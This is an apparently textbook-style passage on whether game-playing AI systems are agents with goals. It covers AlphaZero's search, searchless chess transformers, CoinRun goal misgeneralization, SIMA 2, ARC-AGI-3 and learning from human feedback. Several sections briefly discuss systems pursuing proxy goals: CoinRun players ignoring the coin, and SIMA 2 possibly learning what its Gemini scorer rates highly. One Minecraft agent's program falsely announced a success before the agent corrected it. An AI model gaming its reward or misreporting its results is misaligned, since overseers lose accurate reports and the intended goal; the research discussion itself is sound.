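Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* also compares AlphaGo Zero with the same kind of network trained on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better but lost to AlphaGo Zero. In 2017, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

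### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero has one neural network with weights $\theta$. It takes in a position $s$ and produces two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, and $v$ is an estimate of the result, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. AlphaZero could simply play the most probable move. Instead it uses the network to guide a search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time:

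1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network gives its probabilities and its estimate $v$ for the new position.
3. The program adds the position to the tree and updates the records of every move on the path with this estimate, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

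The "most promising" move is the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gave to move $a$ in position $s$. $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average estimate from those simulations. The sum over $b$ adds up the visits to all the legal moves, and the constant $c$ sets how much the program explores. The first part of the formula favours moves with high average estimates, and the second part adds a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

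Suppose White has three legal moves, the search has already run 16 simulations from this position, and $c = 1$. The square root is then 4.

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Castle | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sacrifice the queen | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The next simulation tries castling, although the network's first choice was to take the pawn. Suppose this simulation leads to a strong reply for Black, and the network estimates the resulting position at −0.40 for White. The average for castling falls to $(5 \times 0.20 - 0.40)/6 = 0.10$, and its total falls to 0.28. The total for taking the pawn is still 0.32, so the simulation after that tries taking the pawn. The search will eventually try the queen sacrifice again, because the bonus for that move grows as the search tries the others.

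AlphaZero plays the move that its search visited most often. Searching makes it much stronger. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero, which uses the same selection rule, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching.

### Self-play as a source of right answers

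During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move and chooses moves in proportion to their visits. It also adds some random noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, so that unlikely moves get a chance. Suppose the 800 visits in the example end up as 200 for taking the pawn, 560 for castling and 40 for the sacrifice. Dividing by 800 gives the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (0.25, 0.70, 0.05)$. The network's own probabilities were $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, so the search has corrected it. When the game is over, the program also knows the result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

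$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. If White wins after the network had estimated the position at 0.1, the first term is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$, and training moves the estimate upwards. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search, so next time the network will rate castling more highly before any search begins. The next search then starts from better guesses and produces better corrections.

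In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero at chess by running this cycle for nine hours and 44 million games, which 5,000 specialised processors generated. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. The final version of the study, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reports that AlphaZero played Stockfish 1,000 times, won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, and Stockfish about 60 million.

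The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a player can be both general and strong. But only the method is general, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game.

Each adjustment of the weights looks just like supervised learning, with an input, a correct answer and an error. The whole process is reinforcement learning because the answers come from AlphaZero's own play, where its moves helped decide both the result and which positions came up. AlphaZero therefore seems to pass Butlin's test of learning from consequences. It is a mixed case, though, because its search uses rules that programmers supplied, and Butlin doubts that a program that only plans with a supplied model is an agent.

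### Grandmaster chess without search

One chess program separates the criteria more clearly than any of these. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the resulting 15 billion or so labelled examples to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the program predicts the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without looking ahead at possible replies.

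The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. It was weaker against other programs, with a rating of 2,299 in the researchers' own tournament, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled the data and 2,470 for AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move.

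This player is as autonomous as the others. Once connected to Lichess, it can play all day without anyone approving its moves. But it isn't an agent by Butlin's test, because it learned from shuffled positions and its own moves never affected what it saw next in training. Stockfish had already calculated the consequences of moves for it. The player is similar to the copy of DQN that learned from recorded moves, except that its teacher, Stockfish, uses search.

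The searchless player also does badly on Kenton and colleagues' question of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. For example, the rules of chess could change so that stalemate counted as a win instead of a draw. If a programmer gave AlphaZero's search the new rule, it would start to steer towards any stalemates it could find, even with the same weights. The searchless player would keep treating stalemate as a draw until somebody relabelled the data and retrained it.

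A behavioural test of goals gives a more favourable answer. "It is trying to win" is a short description that predicts most of the player's moves well, as it does for any strong player. But the description fails when the player is winning easily. Ruoss and colleagues show a position where it could force checkmate in three moves but chose a line that takes five. Stockfish had labelled both moves as a 100% chance of winning, so the player had no basis for preferring the faster one. The player also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or lose a game it was almost certain to win.

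Samuel had met the same problem in 1959. If a program calculates that every move leads to a winning position, it has no basis for choosing a move that makes progress, and several of Samuel's early attempts at learning failed because of this. He gave the program what he called a "sense of direction" by reducing a score slightly for each step between the current position and the one that earned it, so that a nearer win counted for more. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish instead. When the top five moves all have a predicted chance of winning above 99%, their program plays the move that Stockfish rates best. Without this help, a better description of the player's goal might be "stay in positions that Stockfish would rate as winning", which usually leads to a win but is a different goal from winning.

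All of this assumes that the player doesn't look ahead, which nobody has established. It performs no explicit search, but Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer might learn to carry out some steps of a search from one layer to the next. They found that deeper networks of the same size tended to play better, up to about 16 layers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind the engine Leela Chess Zero, mentions research on look-ahead inside one of the team's older networks. If the transformer does search internally, it is closer to AlphaZero than its training suggests.

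General language models can also play chess from the written record of a game. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023. It had a rating of 1,755 against other programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. They left out GPT-4 because at that time it struggled to finish a game without an illegal move. Both models are long out of date, so these results don't show how well language models play now.

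Stronger play would not settle whether a model trained only to continue game records has the goal of winning. Such a model learns what people tend to play next, so if the players in the record would have blundered, the right continuation is a blunder. Maia is a program designed to work this way. Its developers trained it on 12 million human games to predict the moves of players at different levels. Even when Maia is winning, its goal is better described as playing what a person of a given strength would play than as winning.

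### Is the difference in the program or in its use?

Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to label positions, to compete in their tournament, and to finish games their own player was already winning. The labelling took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. Few people would call Stockfish an agent when it was labelling, since its answers were saved to a file and never affected its later inputs. Yet it ran essentially the same search as when it competed. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used a newer Stockfish to label positions for training another searchless player.

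The engine's autonomy depends on how people use it, and so does part of its apparent pursuit of a goal. Stockfish looks for the best move for whichever side is to move. When an analyst steps through an old game, it runs the same kind of search for White and Black in turn. In a match it plays only for White because the bridge program requests a move only on White's turn, so nothing inside the engine has to favour White. The engine searches for a good move in the current position on its own, but the sustained effort to win for one side comes from the engine and the bridge program together.

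### A player that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters. The only way to score is to touch a coin, which earns 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs on computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the programs still got through the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored it and ran to the end.

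This player kept all its skill at jumping and dodging but used it to reach a place that no longer earned anything, whereas a broken tool does its job badly or stops. Langosco and colleagues call the player's behaviour *goal misgeneralization*. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which a player in unfamiliar conditions gets stuck or does nothing sensible. To make the distinction precise, they applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices to paths through a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a simulated player was an agent when it reliably went to where the goal used to be, and about 7% when it had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere.

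A tool can also do the wrong thing skilfully, so this alone does not distinguish an agent from a tool. A satellite navigation system with last week's address still in it will guide a driver accurately to the wrong house, but a person entered that address. Nobody told the CoinRun player to reach the end of the level, and it was rewarded for exactly what the designers wanted, which was getting the coin. It learned to aim for the end during training, because the coin was there in every training level.

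It is less clear whether the player was aiming for the wall where the coin used to be or simply aiming to go right. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the player reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But the training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The coin's presence made no discernible difference to that estimate. So the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, moving right and reaching the wall, which makes it doubtful that the system as a whole had one goal.

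Programs learned substitute goals in other games too. Those trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Programs trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, programs earned points for opening chests with keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. This resembles the behavior of the language model that fetched a useless key in Arghal and colleagues' mazes, but in this case the training history offers an explanation, because keys had always been scarce.

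Someone who doubts that the CoinRun player has a goal could describe it as a device that follows a short rule from inputs to outputs: "Press right, and jump when something is in the way." This rule covers much of what the player does. Langosco and colleagues computed the agent and device probabilities only for the small grid, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, so nobody has ruled out this account for CoinRun. The maze players are harder to explain this way, because getting to a corner of an unfamiliar maze takes more than a habit of moving up and right.

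Alternatively, the player may not recognise a coin in an unusual place, which would be a failure of perception more than of aim. It may also respond to the coin a little, since players missed it somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) also found that a standard player did slightly better than its baseline, by 3.63%, but suggests that the player may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

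One can also object that the player did nothing wrong by the standard of its training. Nothing in the training levels showed that the goal was the coin rather than the end of the level, and the player earned nearly all the available reward. On this view, "the wrong goal" means a mismatch with what the designers intended, and the remedy is to give the player evidence of their intent. This works well in practice. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, players became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for players to find it anywhere.

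*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* reports that a player learned to go for the coin using a method that let it keep learning on the changed levels without any reward there. Such a player can discover that the coin and the end of the level are now in different places. But without reward, its new experience can't show which one the designers cared about, so something in the method's design has to steer the player towards the coin. A person may still be choosing the program's goal, though less visibly than with Samuel's plus sign.

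## What changes in virtual worlds where no score says what to do?

Samuel's checkers program could win or lose, and DQN had a score to raise. But in Minecraft, a player can dig for diamonds, build a castle, keep sheep or walk in one direction for hours, and the game ranks none of these above the others. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) points out in *SIMA 2* that research on reinforcement learning long sidestepped two questions that can't be avoided in an open world: which task to pursue, and how to tell whether an attempt is making progress.

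After choosing a task such as "gather wood", researchers still need a way to tell whether an agent has completed it. The rules of chess define checkmate, but most virtual worlds have no such rule for gathering wood, and commercial games rarely let other programs read their internal state to check how much wood a player has. The SIMA Team judged attempts in three ways. In simulations built for research, it read the true state of the world. In most commercial games, it used programs that looked for on-screen text indicating success. For tasks that neither method could handle, five people watched a video of each attempt and decided whether it had succeeded.

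### From short commands to requests

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) as a system that follows instructions in many games. It learned more than 600 skills, such as "turn left" and "climb the ladder", according to Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025). A person had to break longer tasks into steps. It had learned language only from descriptions of the gameplay in its training data, so it knew few other words. It could not reply because it output only keyboard and mouse commands.

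SIMA 2 has a Gemini model at its core, specifically Flash-Lite, a small version that responds quickly. It plays in a cycle:

1. It receives an instruction and recent video frames from the game, along with a record of its own earlier reasoning and replies. It gets no hidden information about the game.
2. It produces text, which can contain private reasoning, a reply to the user, and actions. The actions can use 96 keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements.
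3. An ordinary program turns the actions into key presses and mouse movements. The game responds, and new frames arrive.

When a user asked SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and went there. In the space game No Man's Sky, another user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. SIMA 2 walked over to one, read the text that appeared on the screen, and reported that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. SIMA 2 had to act to find the answer, which a chatbot looking at a single picture could not have done.

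Most of the training was imitation learning from recordings of people playing. Some players played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The SIMA Team thinks the pairs' recordings link language to action better, because the instruction came before the action, whereas a description written later may not match what the player was trying to do. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of examples. Finally, SIMA 2 practised by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check whether it had succeeded. By Butlin's test, that last stage matters most, because that is when the results of SIMA 2's own actions shaped what it learned.

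In the games used for training, SIMA 2 had an average success rate of 65%, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The people had experience with these games but often ran out of time, as some tasks allowed only three seconds. SIMA 2 came closest to them at handling objects and did worse at fighting and gathering resources. Extensive knowledge of games wasn't enough to play them with a keyboard and mouse. Without the training on gameplay, the underlying Flash-Lite model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks that programs could check, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%.

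Some of the tests also required SIMA 2 to stop soon after completing the task. This is a useful check on whether a system is pursuing the stated goal, and the CoinRun player would have failed it.

The SIMA Team also tested two games that it had left out of training. In ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 only ever completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. SIMA 2's overall success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game. People who had never played the games succeeded at only about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA on their first attempts. However, they improved enough within two or three tasks that they were no longer beginners, while SIMA 2 needs further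 training to improve that much.

### One model sets the tasks and another marks them

To supply this training without more human players, the SIMA Team used Gemini to answer both of the questions that an open world raises. The process has four steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and proposes something SIMA 2 can probably do there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
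3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100. It follows a rubric that covers whether SIMA 2 completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts, and the improved version starts again.

The task setter also receives SIMA 2's past scores, so it can assign more practice on weak skills. For example, ASKA's crafting menu differs from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 learned to use it only after the task setter had focused on that skill.

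The researchers first tested the scoring and training alone, using a fixed list of ASKA tasks such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience. But the same reward model produced these scores and guided the training, so some of the gain could come from SIMA 2 learning to do what Gemini scores highly, much as the CoinRun player learned a substitute for the coin.

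A second experiment also used the task setter and ended with a test in ASKA. People gave the improved SIMA 2 step-by-step instructions to advance from the beginning of the game, and it built a shelter within an hour. Neither SIMA 1 nor the original SIMA 2 got nearly as far. This result is harder to dismiss because the game itself determined whether there was a shelter.

The same process works in worlds that no programmer has built. Genie 3 is a neural network that generates an interactive 3D scene from a description or a picture and predicts each new frame from the player's actions. This world model serves as the agent's environment, not as part of the agent. SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had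 not practised. Generated scenes have no inventory or mission log for a program to check, so an observer has to judge the attempts, and Gemini did this again here.

SIMA 2 still struggles with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether a goal has been met. It also has a short memory, because its input has to stay small for it to respond quickly enough. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a new version of the world generator, with sound and more advanced physics. SIMA 2 seems to have no successor yet.

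### Whose goals are these?

In the full process, Gemini wrote the individual tasks that SIMA 2 practised, and nobody at Google DeepMind did. Whether the system chose its own goals depends on whether Gemini counts as part of it. SIMA 2 receives each task as a sentence whether a person or Gemini wrote it, so SIMA 2 alone doesn't choose its goals any more than it did when people gave the instructions.

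The task setter, SIMA 2 and the reward model together choose what to practise, but the tasks are means to an end that people chose. The researchers told the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance in ASKA, and they adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with human preferences. With a different prompt, the same three models might have practised exploring caves instead. This arrangement fits Chai and Railton's description of most AI systems, except that the sub-goals here concern what to learn.

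People also get many of their goals from parents, teachers and employers, and we still say that those goals are theirs. One difference is that a person can weigh a suggested goal against others and turn it down, whereas SIMA 2's training rewards it for doing what it is told. In one of the SIMA Team's examples, the researchers connected SIMA 2 to Gemini Pro, which watched the game and sent it instructions at intervals. A user told the combined system to do the opposite of every later command. It then stayed on the ground when told to jump and went left when told to go right. Although this looked like disobedience, the system was still obeying the user, like Franklin and Graesser's agent that obeys George.

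### Built-in curiosity

Designers can also leave out the tasks and build in a reward for discovering things. Jürgen Schmidhuber described "curious" systems based on a world model in 1991. In a simple version, the system predicts what it will see after each action and receives a reward equal to its error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next observation and $s_{t+1}$ is the actual one. Opening an unfamiliar door brings a large reward the first time. After a few visits the system predicts the room behind it correctly, the reward disappears, and the system goes to look for something else. No person has to name a task or judge an attempt.

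A well-known flaw of this reward is that the system could watch a television showing random static for ever, because it can never predict the static. A common remedy is to reward the system for improving its predictions rather than for its prediction errors. Suppose its errors at the door on four visits are 10, 6, 3 and 1, while those at the television are 10, 10, 10 and 10. The system now receives rewards of 4, 3 and 2 at the door and none at the television. The SIMA Team similarly suggests that a task setter could look for tasks that are likely to produce learning progress.

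A curious system is much less like a tool than SIMA 2 is, since it may spend its time on things that are no use to anyone. Its designer still chose the drive, as Samuel chose the sign of the piece count in checkers, but didn't choose what the system would explore. It is less clear that such a system has goals. One that only seeks surprise from moment to moment may never aim at any particular result, which is why some researchers combine curiosity with a mechanism that picks explicit targets and practises reaching them.

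People can also set the goal and leave the exploring to the system. Dreamer, a reinforcement learning system, had to collect diamonds in Minecraft. According to Scientific American, Dreamer learned to do this by trial and error, without videos of human play, and used its world model to "imagine" what might happen before it acted.

### Skills stored as programs

Voyager, a 2023 system that plays Minecraft, also had a language model choose its tasks, but it learned without changing the model's weights. For each task, the model wrote a program that controlled the character. If the program worked, Voyager added it to a library and could reuse it in later tasks, so it could do more after a day of play than at the start. A person can read a skill stored this way, unlike a change to a network's weights. The skill also remains available after the conversation that produced it ends, which solves the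 coding agent's problem of forgetting a lesson by the next session.

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a newly generated Minecraft world and asked them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the closest thing the game has to a final opponent. The agents received no strategy, roles or ready-made skills. They wrote programs to control their characters, and shared notes and messages. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

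People had chosen the goal, but it gave the agents almost no guidance along the way, so they had to judge their own progress and sometimes got it wrong. One agent's program announced a success that had not happened, and the agent corrected the message two minutes later. The fight with the dragon took nearly 14 hours, partly because the dragon kept recovering. About 21 hours into the run, an agent called auratian pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars were healing the dragon, and worked out that the players could reach them by stacking dirt. The team spent the next four hours and forty minutes destroying the crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one. The agents adopted this sub-goal without being told to, because their attacks weren't working.

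The agents also built up a collection of skills, as Voyager did. Nineteen minutes into the run, one of them warned the others about a quirk in the crafting commands. All four agents later used a function that avoids the quirk, and it appeared in 655 of their programs. Their general instructions included building reusable tools and recording lessons, but didn't specify which tools or lessons.

This was one run on the Easy setting, so it can't show how often such a team would succeed. The software that connected the agents to the game let them detect exactly which blocks and creatures were nearby, even behind solid rock, and could plan their walking routes. SIMA 2 has to work from the picture alone, and the games researcher Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from visual input "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Other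 people have also reported dragon kills, one using a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools and another using a fixed world on the Peaceful setting.

Faldor and colleagues add that Gemini 4 Argon had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. The agents may well have drawn most of the steps towards the dragon from that data. If so, the run is better evidence that they can carry out a long plan than that they can work out what to do in an unfamiliar world.

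### Games that hide their aim

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) removes this advantage. The test consists of small puzzle games designed to be unlike any existing game. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of keys and sometimes a pointer, and gets no instructions. The player has to find out by acting what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves occasionally complete it, which gives the player a clue about the aim. Even a million random moves should not be enough to complete the later levels.

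People can solve all the games, and the score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed when they first played. Later levels count for more, and *Schema* (2026) notes that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets about a quarter of the credit for it. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline.

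AI systems went from almost nothing to this standard within nine months. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores for March and July. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Results from 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning |
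|---|---|---|
| March, best model | 0.51% | – |
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December, GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December, Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December, Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan, so it built a world model in text while it played.

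The two columns differ because of the program around the model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, the program also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. Without a record of what it has tried, a model has to keep working out again what the game is about. Like the chess engine's sustained effort to win for one side, a system's ability to work out a goal therefore depends on the loop program as well as the model.

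The ARC Prize Foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities the test measures, and describes it as deciding what to aim for without instructions. But a designer chose each game's winning condition, which the system must discover and meet to get any credit. This is closer to working out what someone else wants than to choosing a goal. A system that understood a game perfectly but chose to arrange the coloured cells into patterns would score zero, even though it would have a better claim to have set its own goal than a system that won every level.

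## Does learning from people make a system more of an agent or more of a tool?

SIMA 2 looks like a tool because it learned most of what it does from recordings of people playing and spends its time carrying out people's instructions. But fitting itself to people can also make a system seem more of an agent. For example, suppose two kitchen robots have received no instructions. One waits for a command. The other sees its owner take out flour, eggs and a cake tin, and turns on the oven. The second robot fits itself to its owner much more closely than the first, yet it seems more of an agent because it had to work out what the owner was trying to do.

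Systems can learn from people in several ways, which differ widely in how much the system has to work out for itself. Some systems only have to reproduce a person's next action. Others have to predict what a person will approve of, or infer a goal that nobody has stated.

### Why copies drift off course

A program that learns to drive by copying recordings of a careful driver is trained only on the situations that careful drivers get into. Sooner or later it steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the edge of the road. The recordings contain no examples of what to do there, so it is likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations it was trained on.

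Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$. Suppose that in the situations the expert meets, the copy $\hat{\pi}$ chooses differently from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$. Then

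$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

and in some tasks the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length. A longer task gives the copy more chances to make a first mistake, and also more steps for that mistake to spoil. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1 in 1,000 and a first mistake ruins every later step. Over 100 steps, the copy spoils about 5 steps on average. Over 200 steps it spoils about 19, nearly four times as many.

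Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It lets the copy make its mistakes while the expert is still available to correct them:

1. The expert performs the task, and a learner trains to copy the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself and records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The learner trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

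With enough rounds and enough data, the best of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When an expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake is irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

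The researchers tested this in a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, where a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. More laps of human driving did not improve the plain copy, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the plain copy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the copy had no example of how to get over an obstacle from right beside it. The version trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but the expert then supplied the right move for that position.

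The square in the first bound can sometimes be avoided. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies copies trained to maximise the probability they give to the expert's recorded actions. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the guarantee for such a copy does not get worse as the task gets longer. But this assumes that the copy can match the expert exactly. The kart's controller probably couldn't, because it only added up weighted colours from a very coarse picture.

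DAgger also complicates Butlin's test of agency. It is a form of supervised learning, but the learner's outputs affect what it sees next in training, because its driving determines which situations the expert labels. However, the expert still gives the learner the right answer for each situation, and no information about which situations are better to be in. The learner steers back to the middle of the track by copying the expert, without learning what the expert knows about the edge.

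### Praise and criticism

A trainer who can't perform a task may still be able to tell when someone else does it well. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a method that relies on this ability. A person watches a program act and presses one key to praise it or another to criticize it. The program learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts how much praise action $a$ will get in situation $s$, then takes the action with the highest prediction.

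People praise an action slightly after it happens. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, a simulated car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, much faster than a person can comment on each one. Knox and Stone assumed that each key press of feedback referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. The latest action therefore gets none of the credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

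A TAMER program maximises only the approval it expects for its present action, whereas DQN adds up expected future rewards. TAMER doesn't need to predict later rewards because the trainer has already considered what the action will lead to. In the game where a character can grab a coin or climb a ladder to a bigger prize, a trainer who knew about the prize would praise climbing, and the program would climb without learning what was at the top. If someone removed the prize, the program would go on climbing until the trainer objected.

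A system learns very fast when a person supplies the foresight. Nine people, some of whom could not program, trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. One reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone cite needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. The strongest program in their comparison learned nothing in its first 500 games but overtook TAMER with more practice, clearing more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games.

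A program that chooses actions only by predicting which ones a person will approve of can still outplay that person. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a neural network to make these predictions, and nine people each trained it for 15 minutes on an Atari bowling game. All nine programs matched or beat their own trainer's average score.

By Butlin's test, a TAMER program is hardly more of an agent than a copy is. It learns from judgements of its own actions, but it never learns to take one action because that makes a better one possible later. Knox and Stone treat predicting praise as a supervised learning problem. The program and its trainer together behave like an agent with foresight, which the trainer supplies.

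### A reward made from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave more of the work to the system. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network learns a reward $\hat{r}$ that explains these answers. It assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

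$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the system observed and did at each moment of a clip. If the rewards in the two clips add up to 3 and 2, the formula predicts that the person will choose the first with probability $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) = 0.73$. If the person chooses the second, training raises the reward for what happened there and lowers it for what happened in the first. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learner practises to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can, and its attempts supply new clips to compare.

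The researchers used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot learned to land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. It would be hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, and nobody could demonstrate one with that body. The method also performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on eight standard robot simulations, using 700 comparisons for each in place of the true reward. In a driving game called Enduro, human judgements worked better than the game's score with the same learning algorithm, because people gave the system credit for catching up with other cars before it could pass any.

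This system learns to do one thing for the sake of another, so it passes Butlin's test. The people comparing clips did not have to know how a backflip works, and the robot learned for itself how to crouch and push off. Its goal came entirely from people, but nobody had shown it the movements it used to reach that goal or praised them one by one.

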